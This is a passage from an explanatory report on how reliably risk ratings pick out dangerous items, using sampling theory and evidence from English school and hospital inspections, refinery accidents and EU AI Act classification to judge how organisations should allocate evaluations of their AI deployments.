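An evaluation can also miss a danger in a deployment it covers. In auditing, the PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, since an auditor may check every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. If an evaluation caught the danger 80% of the time, the number needed would rise from 124 to about 155.

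A limit on the number of dangerous deployments does not by itself limit the harm, because a rating, unlike a recorded value, sets no maximum loss. If the organisation assumes that no deployment has an expected loss above 100, the low tier's total expected loss after 13 clean tests could be as high as about 8,300, roughly 20 times the 400 estimated from the sample.

These calculations also require testers to choose the 13 low-rated deployments at random. Testers would probably find more dangers by choosing the deployments that look most suspicious, but GAO warns auditors not to project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. A danger found in a hand-picked deployment therefore does not represent 31 others, and a clean result gives no statistical limit for the 387 untested deployments.

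### Estimating variation from a small pilot

The organisation could replace its figure of 0.5, which comes from its own ratings, with an estimate from a pilot sample. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) compared two ways of dividing an experiment's participants between two groups, such as people who receive a treatment and people who don't. One is to put half the participants in each group. The other is to run a pilot, estimate how much outcomes vary in each group, and use Neyman allocation to divide the participants in the main experiment.

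A proof shows that Neyman allocation can at most halve the variance of the result, but that the possible loss has no limit. The gain comes close to that maximum when one group hardly varies. The loss can be severe if the pilot happens to show little variation in a group that actually varies a lot, because the researchers then put too few people in that group and its estimated average becomes very unreliable.

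In simulations with a pilot of 20 and equal variation in both groups, Neyman allocation raised the mean squared error by 2.9% when outcomes were normally distributed. The increase was 17% to 26% when outcomes were skewed or heavy-tailed, so that a few extreme values accounted for much of the variation. With a pilot of 50, the increases were 1.5% and 6% to 13%, respectively. Blackwell and colleagues argued in 2022 that the method can work well with small pilots, but Cai and Rafi reply that the 2022 simulations used only normally distributed outcomes.

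Cai and Rafi also examined ten completed experiments from a registry used by economists. In nine, outcomes varied about equally within each group, so an even split would have been close to the best division. The tenth offered bank customers in the Philippines a savings account they could not draw on until they reached a goal. After a year, savings varied two to three times as much among customers who got the offer as among the others, which ought to favor Neyman allocation. But the median change among those offered the account was zero, while the largest gains exceeded 100,000 pesos. For this outcome, Neyman allocation would have needed a pilot of roughly 500 to 1,000 customers to do better than an even split.

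The percentages don't apply directly to a fleet with three tiers of different sizes, but losses in the low tier are heavy-tailed in the same way. A pilot of 20 random low-rated deployments has a 66% chance of missing all eight. If it did, its results would support the assumed standard deviation of 0.5, and the low tier would get 13 of the next 40 evaluations. If the pilot included one of the eight, the estimate would rise to about 22 and the low tier would get 38. Intermediate results are very unlikely, so the organisation's budget would depend largely on whether the pilot happened to include one of the eight.

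### Remedies and their costs

Hidiroglou and Srinath describe two ways to limit how much an extreme unit counts after it has been sampled. The first reduces the unit's weight to one, so that it represents only itself, and raises the other units' weights to make up the total. The second, winsorizing, pulls an extreme value back to a boundary based on the rest of the sample. Both make the estimated total too low on average.

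In the example fleet, trimming the weight to one lowers the estimate after a single find from about 3,450 to 499, which is 100 for the deployment found and 399 for the others. The average estimate over all possible samples is then about 430, while the true total is 1,192. If losses are exactly 100 and 1, trimming still reduces the root mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, from about 1,500 to about 770. But always answering 400, regardless of the sample, would give an error of 792, so trimming is hardly more accurate than assuming that every low rating is right.

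Smoothing, which moves extreme weights closer to typical ones, has a similar weakness. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, it performed well when the weights were unrelated to the quantity being estimated, but it could cause marked bias when they were related. The weights in the example fleet come from materiality ratings, which are meant to predict loss, so an organisation has little reason to expect the weights to be unrelated to what it is estimating.

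Hedging the allocation before sampling avoids this kind of bias. Cai and Rafi tried three hedges and thought the most promising was raising each estimated standard deviation to a power between 0 and 1 before calculating the shares. In their two-group experiments, a power of 1 gives Neyman allocation and a power of 0 gives an even split. The constant that Liu and colleagues added to their estimated standard deviations has a similar effect. All these hedges lose some precision when the groups differ as much as estimated.

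Raising the standard deviations to the power of 0.5 changes the medium tier's from 5 to about 2.2 and the low tier's from 0.5 to about 0.7, and the low tier gets 24 of the 40 evaluations. The organisation could also follow Rivest's second model and plan for one deployment in the low tier that should have been rated high. That tier would then get 34 evaluations. The table compares these choices. In every case, the organisation evaluates all 20 high-rated deployments.

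| Basis for the allocation | Medium | Low | Standard error if the ratings are right | Standard error if eight are truly high | Chance of finding one of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings taken as correct | 27 | 13 | 83 | 1,700 | 23% |
| Hedge with a power of 0.5 | 16 | 24 | 98 | 1,240 | 39% |
| One hidden deployment assumed | 6 | 34 | 160 | 1,030 | 51% |
| Eight hidden deployments assumed | 2 | 38 | 280 | 1,000 | 55% |

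The milder hedge looks worthwhile. It raises the standard error by 18% if the ratings are right and lowers it by 27% if eight are wrong. Planning for one hidden deployment nearly doubles the standard error if the ratings are right, and it leaves 74 of the 80 medium-rated deployments unevaluated. Increasing the number of low-tier evaluations from 34 to 38 adds very little.

The organisation is unlikely to find most of the eight under any of these allocations. Even if it used all 40 evaluations on the low tier, it would have a 43% chance of finding none of them. Whether it is worth reserving some evaluations for the low tier depends on how often low ratings are wrong in practice.

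## How well do risk ratings predict what inspectors find?

To find out how often low ratings are wrong, someone has to inspect low-rated items as thoroughly as high-rated ones. Organisations seldom do this, because they use ratings to avoid inspecting everything. English schools and hospitals are exceptions, because regulators had risk ratings for them and then inspected large numbers of them regardless of rating, for reasons other than checking the ratings.

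### Schools exempt from inspection

England's schools inspectorate used to give each school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. From 2012 to 2020 the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection, partly to spare them the burden. Inspectors could still visit if a school changed substantially, for instance by taking on another age group, or if a risk assessment of its results, staffing and complaints raised concerns. In the terms this report uses for AI deployments, these schools were a low tier with triggers but no floor.

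Ofsted's own report, *A return to inspection* (2022), covers the full graded inspections of 371 formerly exempt schools in 2021/22, after the exemption ended. On average, these schools had last had one more than 13 years earlier. The inspections found that 17% kept the outstanding grade, 62% dropped to good, and 21%, or about 78 schools, were below good. Officials had assessed the risk at these schools many times during those years without seeing enough cause for an inspection.

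A school that slips from outstanding to good poses little risk, so the 21% of schools that fell below good are a better measure of seriously wrong ratings than the 83% that lost their outstanding grade. But 21% is still high. Among primary schools, 21% of those formerly exempt were below good at their latest inspection, compared with 10% of all primaries in England. For secondary schools, the figures were 21% and 20%, so a parent choosing one could not rely much on an outstanding grade from 13 years earlier.

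During the exemption, inspectors also made 2,900 visits to outstanding schools because of a concern or a major change, and 20% of those visits ended in a grade below good. The rate was almost the same, 21%, among schools where the risk assessment had never led to a visit. This may mean the risk assessment was poor at identifying weaker schools, but Ofsted warns that results during and after the exemption are difficult to compare because of how it chooses schools to inspect.

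Inspectors went first to the schools that had waited longest, and those schools may have been worse than the typical exempt school. Standards had also changed. Of the schools still exempt in 2020, 82% had never been inspected under either of the two most recent sets of criteria, and about a fifth had earned their grade in a lighter kind of inspection used between 2006 and 2009. Some may have been no better when they earned their grade than they were in 2021. However, time since the last inspection cannot be the whole explanation. Inspectors made shorter visits to another 130 schools, most of which had earned their grade since 2015, and found signs that 59% of them might no longer be outstanding.

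In the last year before the inspectorate dropped its headline grades, 40% of the outstanding schools inspected kept that grade, a larger share than in earlier years, though most still lost it. *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* (Whittaker) gives several explanations for the rise. The schools inspected later had not gone as long without an inspection, and schools had had time to learn the new criteria. Inspectors may also have become more lenient after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death. The earlier figures are more accurate if leniency explains most of the rise, but they overstate how many exempt schools had declined if the rise came from inspecting the schools with the longest gaps first.

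Inspectors had visited every exempt school before giving it the top grade. The 400 low-rated deployments in the example fleet may have had no similar check, because staff can rate an AI deployment from a description alone.

### A risk score for hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, used a risk score called Intelligent Monitoring for National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. It drew on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and staff surveys. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, and the CQC expressed the total as a percentage of the worst possible total:

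risk score = sum of indicator scores ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply)

Suppose 100 indicators apply to a trust, and it shows risk on five of them and elevated risk on one. The sum is 7 and the score is 7 ÷ 200, or 3.5%. This puts the trust in the fourth of six bands. The first band is the riskiest and covers scores of 7% or more.

The CQC had committed to inspecting every trust by July 2016 whatever its score, so large teams of specialists examined low-risk trusts as well as high-risk ones. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the results of 103 inspections with each trust's latest score before its inspection. Like the CQC, they counted the top three bands as high risk. They classed a trust as performing poorly if inspectors graded it inadequate or requiring improvement.

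The score classified only 49 of the 103 trusts correctly (47.6%) and put 43 poorly performing trusts in the low-risk bands. These counts mean it flagged 39 of the 82 poor trusts (48%) and 11 of the 21 good ones (52%), so a good trust was slightly more likely to be flagged than a poor one. Choosing 50 trusts at random would have caught about 40 of the poor ones.

Poor performance was so common that a regulator who assumed every trust performed poorly would have been right 80% of the time. Targeting can't save much effort in such a population, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn or to choose trusts at random. An organisation whose AI tools are mostly harmless has more to gain from accurate risk ratings.

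The score did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts, those that inspectors graded inadequate. The researchers tried four cut-offs, and the best one counted only the top band as high risk. Six of the 27 trusts in that band were inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). If the score had no predictive value, a difference this large would still appear about one time in twelve. More than half of the 13 inadequate trusts were outside the top band, though a random choice of 27 trusts would have included only three or four of the 13.

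By this standard, the earlier assumption of eight hidden deployments in the example fleet may be optimistic. If all 20 high-rated deployments deserve their rating and only eight others should have been rated high, the risk staff have found 20 out of 28, or 71%. The hospital score's top band included 46% of the inadequate trusts. At that rate, 20 correct high ratings would leave about 23 deployments in the lower tiers that should have been rated high. This shows that eight is not an extreme case, although the hospital figure is not an estimate for AI.

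### Could better weights have rescued the score?

The hospital score gave every indicator equal weight, so uninformative indicators may have masked the useful ones. *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) used regression to set the weights instead. The researchers used 57 indicators for 120 trusts, fitted the model to the half that the CQC inspected first and predicted the grades of the other half. The model matched every grade in the first half but only 24% in the second, about one percentage point better than chance.

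The regression had almost as many indicators as trusts, so it fitted chance patterns in the first half that did not recur in the second. About 60 trusts are too few to find good weights for 57 indicators even if they exist, so the test is less conclusive than it looks. But the researchers also predicted separate grades for aspects of care such as safety, using only the relevant indicators, and again did no better than chance in the second half. Machine learning methods produced no useful model either.

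Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings*, ran a much larger test on 5,988 general practices, the local surgeries where patients see a family doctor. A model with 32 indicators got 79.7% of the grades right. This sounds good until one notices that inspectors graded 80.5% of the practices good, so a model that always answered "good" would have been slightly more accurate. For this reason the researchers also report kappa, a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

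kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The version used here gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.097 for the general practices and 0.01 for the second half of the hospitals. Inspectors graded 172 practices inadequate. The model predicted that grade for none of them and predicted good for 140.

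Allen and colleagues conclude that the indicators had very limited power to predict grades. The model predicted a grade below good for 232 practices, and 108 of these (47%) were below good, about three times the rate among all practices. Of the 5,756 practices it predicted would be good or better, 14% were below good, compared with 15% overall. The predictions were therefore a sound reason to inspect the 232 practices but almost no reason to skip the rest. The model would probably do worse on other practices, because the researchers tested it on the same ones they had used to fit it.

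| What the rating had to find | Poor performers flagged | Others flagged | Poor share of all | Poor share of those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly performing hospital trusts (top three bands) | 48% | 52% | 80% | 81% |
| Inadequate hospital trusts (top band only) | 46% | 23% | 13% | 9% |
| General practices below good | 12% | 2% | 15% | 14% |

The last two columns matter most to an organisation deciding whether it can ignore its low tier. A low rating went with a noticeably lower risk only for inadequate hospital trusts, and even there the risk was lower by less than a third.

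Inspectors also make mistakes. Allen and colleagues cite research in which CQC inspectors disagreed about the same written cases, and they allow that the grades, the indicators or both may be poor measures of quality. But inspectors' errors would have to be enormous to explain the hospital result. If inspectors misjudged one trust in five, a perfect risk score would still agree with them about the other four. The CQC may also have used other information to decide which trusts to visit first, which could have made the score look better or worse than it was. Griffiths and colleagues report that a previous regulator's scoring system showed early signs of success, so the failure of this one does not prove that every such score will fail.

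### Refineries and the pipe nobody measured

Oil refineries and chemical plants use a formal method called risk-based inspection. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Risk-Based Inspection Improves Safety of Pressure Equipment*, engineers combine the likelihood that each vessel or pipe will fail with the consequences of failure, then rank all the equipment by total risk. The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes the best-known guidance, with principles in API 580 and calculations in API 581.

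Ian Clarke of Zurich Insurance thinks risk-based methods make inspection more effective when engineers apply them well. *The Pitfalls of Risk Based Inspection* (Clarke, 2016) examines two accidents where they did not. In 2010, a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, after hot hydrogen had weakened its steel. Seven workers died. The refinery had rated the risk as low because the exchanger seemed to operate within the industry's accepted safe limits. Those limits were based on past failures, with no laboratory research to support them, and investigators counted at least eight other cases of the same damage within them. The refinery had also inferred the conditions in the hottest parts of the exchanger from measurements made elsewhere.

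A corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, and some 15,000 people sought medical treatment after breathing the smoke. The company's specialists had recommended several times inspecting the whole pipe or replacing it. Managers did neither, partly because someone had lowered, without proper technical review, the thickness at which a pipe triggers an alert, so the pipe appeared to have more life left than it did.

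On 21 June 2019, a pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, causing a fire and three explosions. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's (CSB's) *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) dates the elbow's installation to about 1973. The pipe carried propane with about 2.5% hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic and corrodes steel. One explosion threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River. Six people had minor injuries, damage was estimated at $750 million, and the refinery closed.

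Refineries group piping into circuits, whose parts are supposed to be made of the same material, operate under similar conditions and suffer the same kinds of damage. Inspectors measure the thickness of the pipe wall at selected points. Industry rules allow fewer points where engineers expect even corrosion, and in 1973 the refinery's inspectors expected it in this circuit. Later owners added points, and the circuit had 41 in 2002 and 141 by 2019, but none was on the elbow that failed.

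The elbow was made of different steel from the pieces next to it. Nickel and copper made up about 2.6% of the elbow, compared with 0.03% or less of the adjacent pieces, and steel rich in these metals corrodes faster in hydrofluoric acid. The elbow was stamped with two different steel grades, one faintly visible behind the other. Its wall was 0.322 inch thick when new. The refinery normally replaced piping at 0.180 inch, but the elbow had worn down to 0.011 inch at its thinnest point.

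Specialists had known about this kind of corrosion for years. A technical paper in 2003 recommended a limit of 0.15% for nickel and copper combined, and API included the findings in its guidance in 2007. But the guidance did not require refineries to check every piece of existing pipe, and neither of the last two owners did. API has since told refineries to inspect every carbon-steel piping component in the affected zones at least once.

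Because investigators study equipment that failed, these accidents don't show how often a low risk rating is wrong. For every elbow that burst, thousands of other parts may have been correctly rated low risk. The accidents are more useful for showing how a rating goes wrong.

### Old data and misleading indicators

Some ratings were out of date. The school grades were on average 13 years old, and the data on general practices were more than two years old by the time of the later inspections. Hospital data typically appear many months late, as Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues (2016) note in *Accounting for failure*, a study based on policy documents and interviews with 15 senior figures in the field. Hospital indicators also captured only a single point in time so, as Allen and colleagues point out, one trust may have been improving while another with the same score was getting worse.

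This problem is probably worse for AI. A school usually takes years to decline, but an administrator can give an AI assistant access to the payroll in an afternoon, and a supplier can replace the model overnight. However, an organisation can often check its own AI systems more easily than the CQC can check a hospital. Software can record each new permission and count users every day, so the organisation can update a rating without waiting for an annual form.

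Hospitals' scores were on average only 77 days old when inspections began, so fresher data alone would not have made them accurate predictors. Some indicators had little to do with the quality of care. Beaussier and colleagues note that the share of staff vaccinated against flu counted as much as the number of "never events", serious errors such as operating on the wrong part of the body. Many indicators also compared trusts with one another, so a trust with long waiting lists could look excellent if other trusts' lists were longer. Hospitals had also learned under an earlier rating system to concentrate on whatever the regulator measured.

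Inspectors graded general practices on five aspects of care, but the data had no indicators for safety or leadership, where practices tended to do worst. The hospital data included safety indicators, but 94% of the readings showed no evidence of risk, while inspectors found that most trusts needed to improve their safety.

AI ratings have an advantage over the school grade and the hospital score, which were meant to reveal how well an institution was run. That is hard to judge from a distance. Materiality depends more on what a failure could do, and staff can look up some of this, such as whether a system can make payments, but not how carefully a loan officer reads its recommendations. Ratings that depend heavily on human oversight are therefore likely to share the hospital score's weakness.

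### Averages that hide one bad part

Most NHS data describe a whole trust, so good results in one department can hide bad care in another. The risk score formula made this worse. If 100 indicators applied, a trust with elevated risk on three and no risk on the others scored 6 ÷ 200, or 3%, and went into the second-lowest band, however serious those three problems were.

The Philadelphia measurements show the same effect. CSB found that the average wall thickness was 0.113 inch in the burst elbow and 0.306, 0.307 and 0.287 inch in three adjacent pieces. The average of all four is 0.253 inch, well above the thickness at which the refinery would have replaced them.

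Almost the same problem arises with AI. An organisation may register "office assistant" once in its inventory, even though 200 teams have each set up their own version and one team has connected its version to customer accounts. Repeatedly testing the standard version would then be like adding measuring points everywhere except on the elbow. The organisation can avoid this by rating each use separately, or at least by checking that everything in a group has the same tools, data and permissions before treating it as uniform.

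Averaging can also hide a high score within a single rating. Suppose staff score impact, complexity and reliance from 1 to 5, and a simple, closely supervised tool scores 5 for impact and 1 for the other two. Its average is 2.3, which might put it in the low tier. Using the highest score instead would put it in the high tier.

The CQC could not easily have used the highest score from its 150 indicators. If each of 100 independent indicators has a 2% chance of falsely showing elevated risk, a perfectly good trust has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. With three factors, the chance is 6%. Using the highest score is therefore practical for a short AI questionnaire, though it will put more deployments in the high tier.

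### Raters who disagree

Two people can also give the same item different ratings. A 1999 survey of about 50 British organisations found that roughly half used some form of risk-based inspection, with methods ranging from commercial software to systems built for a single plant. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), thought that different methods might well produce very different results, according to its report *Risk Based Inspection* (2002). It therefore funded an exercise that compared them on the same example cases.

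The European Union's ASSURANCE project, which reported in 2002, had seven teams analyse the risks of one ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed widely, but the teams that worked with probabilities largely agreed on which accidents posed the greatest risk. Teams that looked only at consequences could rank the accidents in a completely different order.

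This result is partly encouraging for AI ratings. An organisation that only needs to know which 20 of its 500 deployments matter most can tolerate large disagreements about the size of each risk, provided its raters rank the deployments in roughly the same order. But if its tiers have fixed thresholds, such as an expected loss above a certain sum, the same disagreements will move deployments between tiers. Raters who weigh likelihood and impact differently may also disagree about the order.

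An organisation can easily measure disagreement by having two people rate the same deployments independently. The raw percentage of matches can overstate their agreement, because some matches happen by chance. In the example fleet, 4% of deployments are high, 16% medium and 80% low. Two raters who assigned tiers at random in those proportions would agree 67% of the time, mostly because both would rate most deployments low. If they agreed on 80% of the deployments, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.4.

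Comparing two people's ratings of the same AI system can reveal that the ratings are unreliable. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because two careful people who read the same incomplete description of the system will probably give it the same wrong rating.

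## How reliable are the ratings given to AI systems?

The owner of an AI system often chooses its risk rating, or writes the description from which someone else works out the rating, whereas the schools and hospitals in England did not choose theirs. A high rating means the owner must spend more time and money. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, cites an estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the European Union's AI Act. The company would presumably avoid much of that expense if the product counted as low-risk. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that firms can therefore gain by placing their systems in a lower category, for example by releasing an educational tool as a general-purpose model, for which the Act has fewer requirements.

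### Rating your own product in the EU

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its strictest requirements on uses it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The requirements for chatbots and systems that generate images or text are lighter, mainly that people be told they are dealing with AI. Most other systems have no mandatory requirements.

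Under Article 6(3), the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) can judge that its own listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

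Software that sorts job applications into folders by job title is plausibly performing a narrow procedural task. If it also puts the most promising applicants at the top of each folder, it influences who gets an interview and is probably high-risk. The phrase "sorts job applications" describes both versions. The EU AI Act defines the risk levels in advance, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that providers will still have to assess and quantify risk when they classify their systems.

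The provider must document its assessment before it sells the system and must register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 80*, a summary of the relevant rule, a national authority can then re-evaluate the system, reclassify it as high-risk and require corrections, and providers that do not comply face fines. An authority must evaluate a system only when it has sufficient reason to think the rating is wrong. Authorities may also make checks of their own, but the Act, like the exemption for England's outstanding schools, sets triggers for checks and no minimum number.

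### What the July 2026 amendment changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register the systems they had exempted. *Modificacion del RIA* (Fernández Hernández, 2025) quotes the Commission's reasoning that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a disproportionate burden. This assumes the providers' ratings are right, but one purpose of registration is to let others check them. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised against the change because they thought it would undermine accountability and public trust. Parliament and the member states then restored the requirement, according to the legal briefing *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026).

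The European Union's July 2026 amendment keeps registration but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for considering the system not high-risk or list the countries where it is available. They still state which of the four conditions they rely on, and they must give an authority the full assessment if it asks. The public can therefore see the conclusion but little of the reasoning. An authority looking for weak arguments now has to request the documents from each provider, whereas before it could start by reading the summaries.

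The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the old definition risked making the high-risk class too broad. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts whatever its purpose. This second rule is close to the idea of materiality because it depends on the consequences of failure, so a provider has to consider them even if it describes its product as a convenience feature.

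The classification rules for Annex III apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2028. It will therefore take years to learn how often providers wrongly exempt systems.

### Government ratings in the United States and Canada

US federal agencies rate the AI systems they use. A White House memorandum of April 2025 defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets a benefit. An agency can overrule the presumption for a particular system if it documents why.

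The agencies' inventories for 2025 separately label systems that were presumed high-impact and then rated down. Outsiders can use this label to find the cases where an agency used its own judgement, but it doesn't show how many of those judgements were wrong. A broad list will include some harmless systems, such as a program that only corrects the spelling in a benefit officer's letters, and an agency is right to rate those down. But the agency that decides also wants to use the system, so the systems it has rated down are an obvious place to look for errors.

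Canada uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make or support administrative decisions. A department answers questions about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the technology, and each answer adds points. The total places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum score. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as more thorough outside review and more human involvement in decisions. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can check the answers.

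A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points on these questions, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% then drops from the third level to the second. The department can therefore get credit for safeguards that nobody has tested, like the bank that lowers a rating because of an untested filter. Adding up points can also hide one serious answer among many mild ones, as it did in the hospital risk score.

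A scoring formula ensures that two people who give the same answers get the same level, but people may answer differently, particularly when asked how much a decision affects someone's life.

### How many systems are hard to classify?

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports an early attempt to classify real systems under draft versions of the law. The researchers sorted 106 systems in the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), most of them from industry. They classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where mistakes can do a lot of harm.

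Some of the uncertainty came from the drafts, and some from missing details about the systems. The law is now final, but the 2026 study of startups shows that missing details are still a problem. The study collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 startups, and classified each startup by its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 startups (11%). One sold battery-analysis software, which might be high-risk if it performs a safety function. Another tracked people's movements on video, and it was unclear from the description whether it could also identify them.

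Of the other 559 startups, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk. appliedAI Institute contrasts this with the Commission's 2021 forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the forecast does not apply to German startups. But the forecast is a share of applications, while the 25.4% is a share of startups, which had about four uses each and counted as high-risk if any one use was. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all the uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The researchers also did not consider whether any startup could use the exception in Article 6(3), so fewer may eventually count as high-risk.

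If the example fleet resembled the startups, staff would be unable to rate about 55 of its 500 deployments from their descriptions. The fleet has no category for "cannot tell", so those 55 must have been rated high, medium or low. Many were probably rated low, since 80% of the fleet is.

### People who classify their own systems

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classified AI systems under the Act. The researchers built a web tool that led users through the legal questions, with definitions and examples. They watched 11 employees use it for their own projects, which included a tool that edits contracts and one that looks for fights in train camera footage. The other 67 then used it alone.

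The observed employees had trouble even with the definition of an AI system. Some knew the term "safety component" from machinery law, where it has a different meaning, and could misclassify a system without noticing. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 mentioned the question of whether other EU laws required an outside safety check of their product, the answer to which can depend on any of 20 laws. Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how many of the 67 chose the right class, so the study shows where mistakes arise but not how common they are.

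Only 9% of the 67 participants opened an expert's contact details, even though the group rated access to an expert as the most helpful kind of support. People who confidently misread a term have no reason to ask for help. Definitions and examples were the most popular materials, which suggests that the Commission's guidelines could help. A draft published in May 2026 gives general principles and examples from various sectors (WSGR Data Advisor, *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026).

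Several employees also got the questions about banned uses wrong because they considered how somebody might misuse the system, while the law is concerned with its intended use. Their instinct is useful for allocating testing, because materiality depends on what could go wrong, including misuse. Even a correct legal class can therefore be a poor guide to materiality, and an organisation that copies its legal classes into its materiality ratings will miss tools that are harmless when used as intended but dangerous if misused.

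### Do experts agree?

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five AI ethics experts from Brazilian and Finnish universities separately judged the risk levels of two open-source systems under the EU AI Act. All five rated a hiring tool high-risk. For the second system, three chose high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. Two systems are too few to estimate a rate of agreement, but the pattern is plausible, because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the experts could recognise it without much interpretation.

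In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls, not materiality, on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by more than one level in only one. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised large disagreements. The assessors disagreed mostly when a document described a control but they had no other evidence to inspect.

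The researchers doubt that such small differences would change their overall results much. A difference of one level matters more for an organisation with only three tiers. In the example fleet's original allocation, the chance of a full evaluation is about one in three for a medium-rated deployment and about one in thirty for a low-rated one. If two reasonable assessors disagree over whether a deployment is medium or low, its chance of a full evaluation could therefore change tenfold.

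### AI systems as raters

AI can rate hundreds of systems quickly, and some results look good. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested how well an AI system classified written scenarios by risk level under the EU AI Act. The system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled. It had more trouble telling limited risk from minimal risk, which the Act defines less clearly. An inventory entry such as "office assistant" contains much less information than these scenarios, which were written for the test.

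The reliability of an AI rater depends heavily on what it does when information is missing. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a language model and human experts agreed on the risk class of 90% of 138 uses of AI. In the other 14 cases, the experts found too little information to choose a class, but the model chose low risk. The model rated 62 uses as limited or low risk, so the experts could not confirm nearly a quarter of those ratings. The overall agreement rate hides this because all the disagreements were among the model's low ratings.

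The startup study let its AI raters answer "uncertain". Five language models classified each use and the majority decided, with ties going to the lower risk. Two people then reviewed every result. The table compares the AI labels with the final ones for the 559 startups.

| Final label after human review | AI label: high-risk | AI label: transparency duties | AI label: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
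| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The reviewers kept the AI label for 501 startups (89.6%), lowered it for 57 and raised it for one. They found no high-risk startup that the AI had missed, but they saw each AI label before choosing their own. The models may have been too cautious. The reviewers may also have questioned a surprising "high-risk" label more readily than an ordinary-looking "low-risk" one, in which case some high-risk startups could remain among the 219. A fairer test would hide the AI label until the reviewers had chosen their own.

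### How companies sort their own risks

NPR, the US public radio network, reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews for new products and features. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Under the new process, according to internal documents that NPR had seen, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. The documents indicated that Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still relied on human experts for new or complex issues.

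Meta's policy is reasonable if its sorting is accurate, since experts who no longer read hundreds of trivial changes have more time for the difficult ones. But the decision that a change is low-risk relies on information from the team that wants to launch it. If 900 of every 1,000 changes went through automatically and 1% of those were wrongly sorted, nine risky changes would reach users without human review.

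The companies that develop the most advanced AI models also decide which of their models are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 such companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that people could easily interpret differently. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check a rating without being responsible for launching a product.

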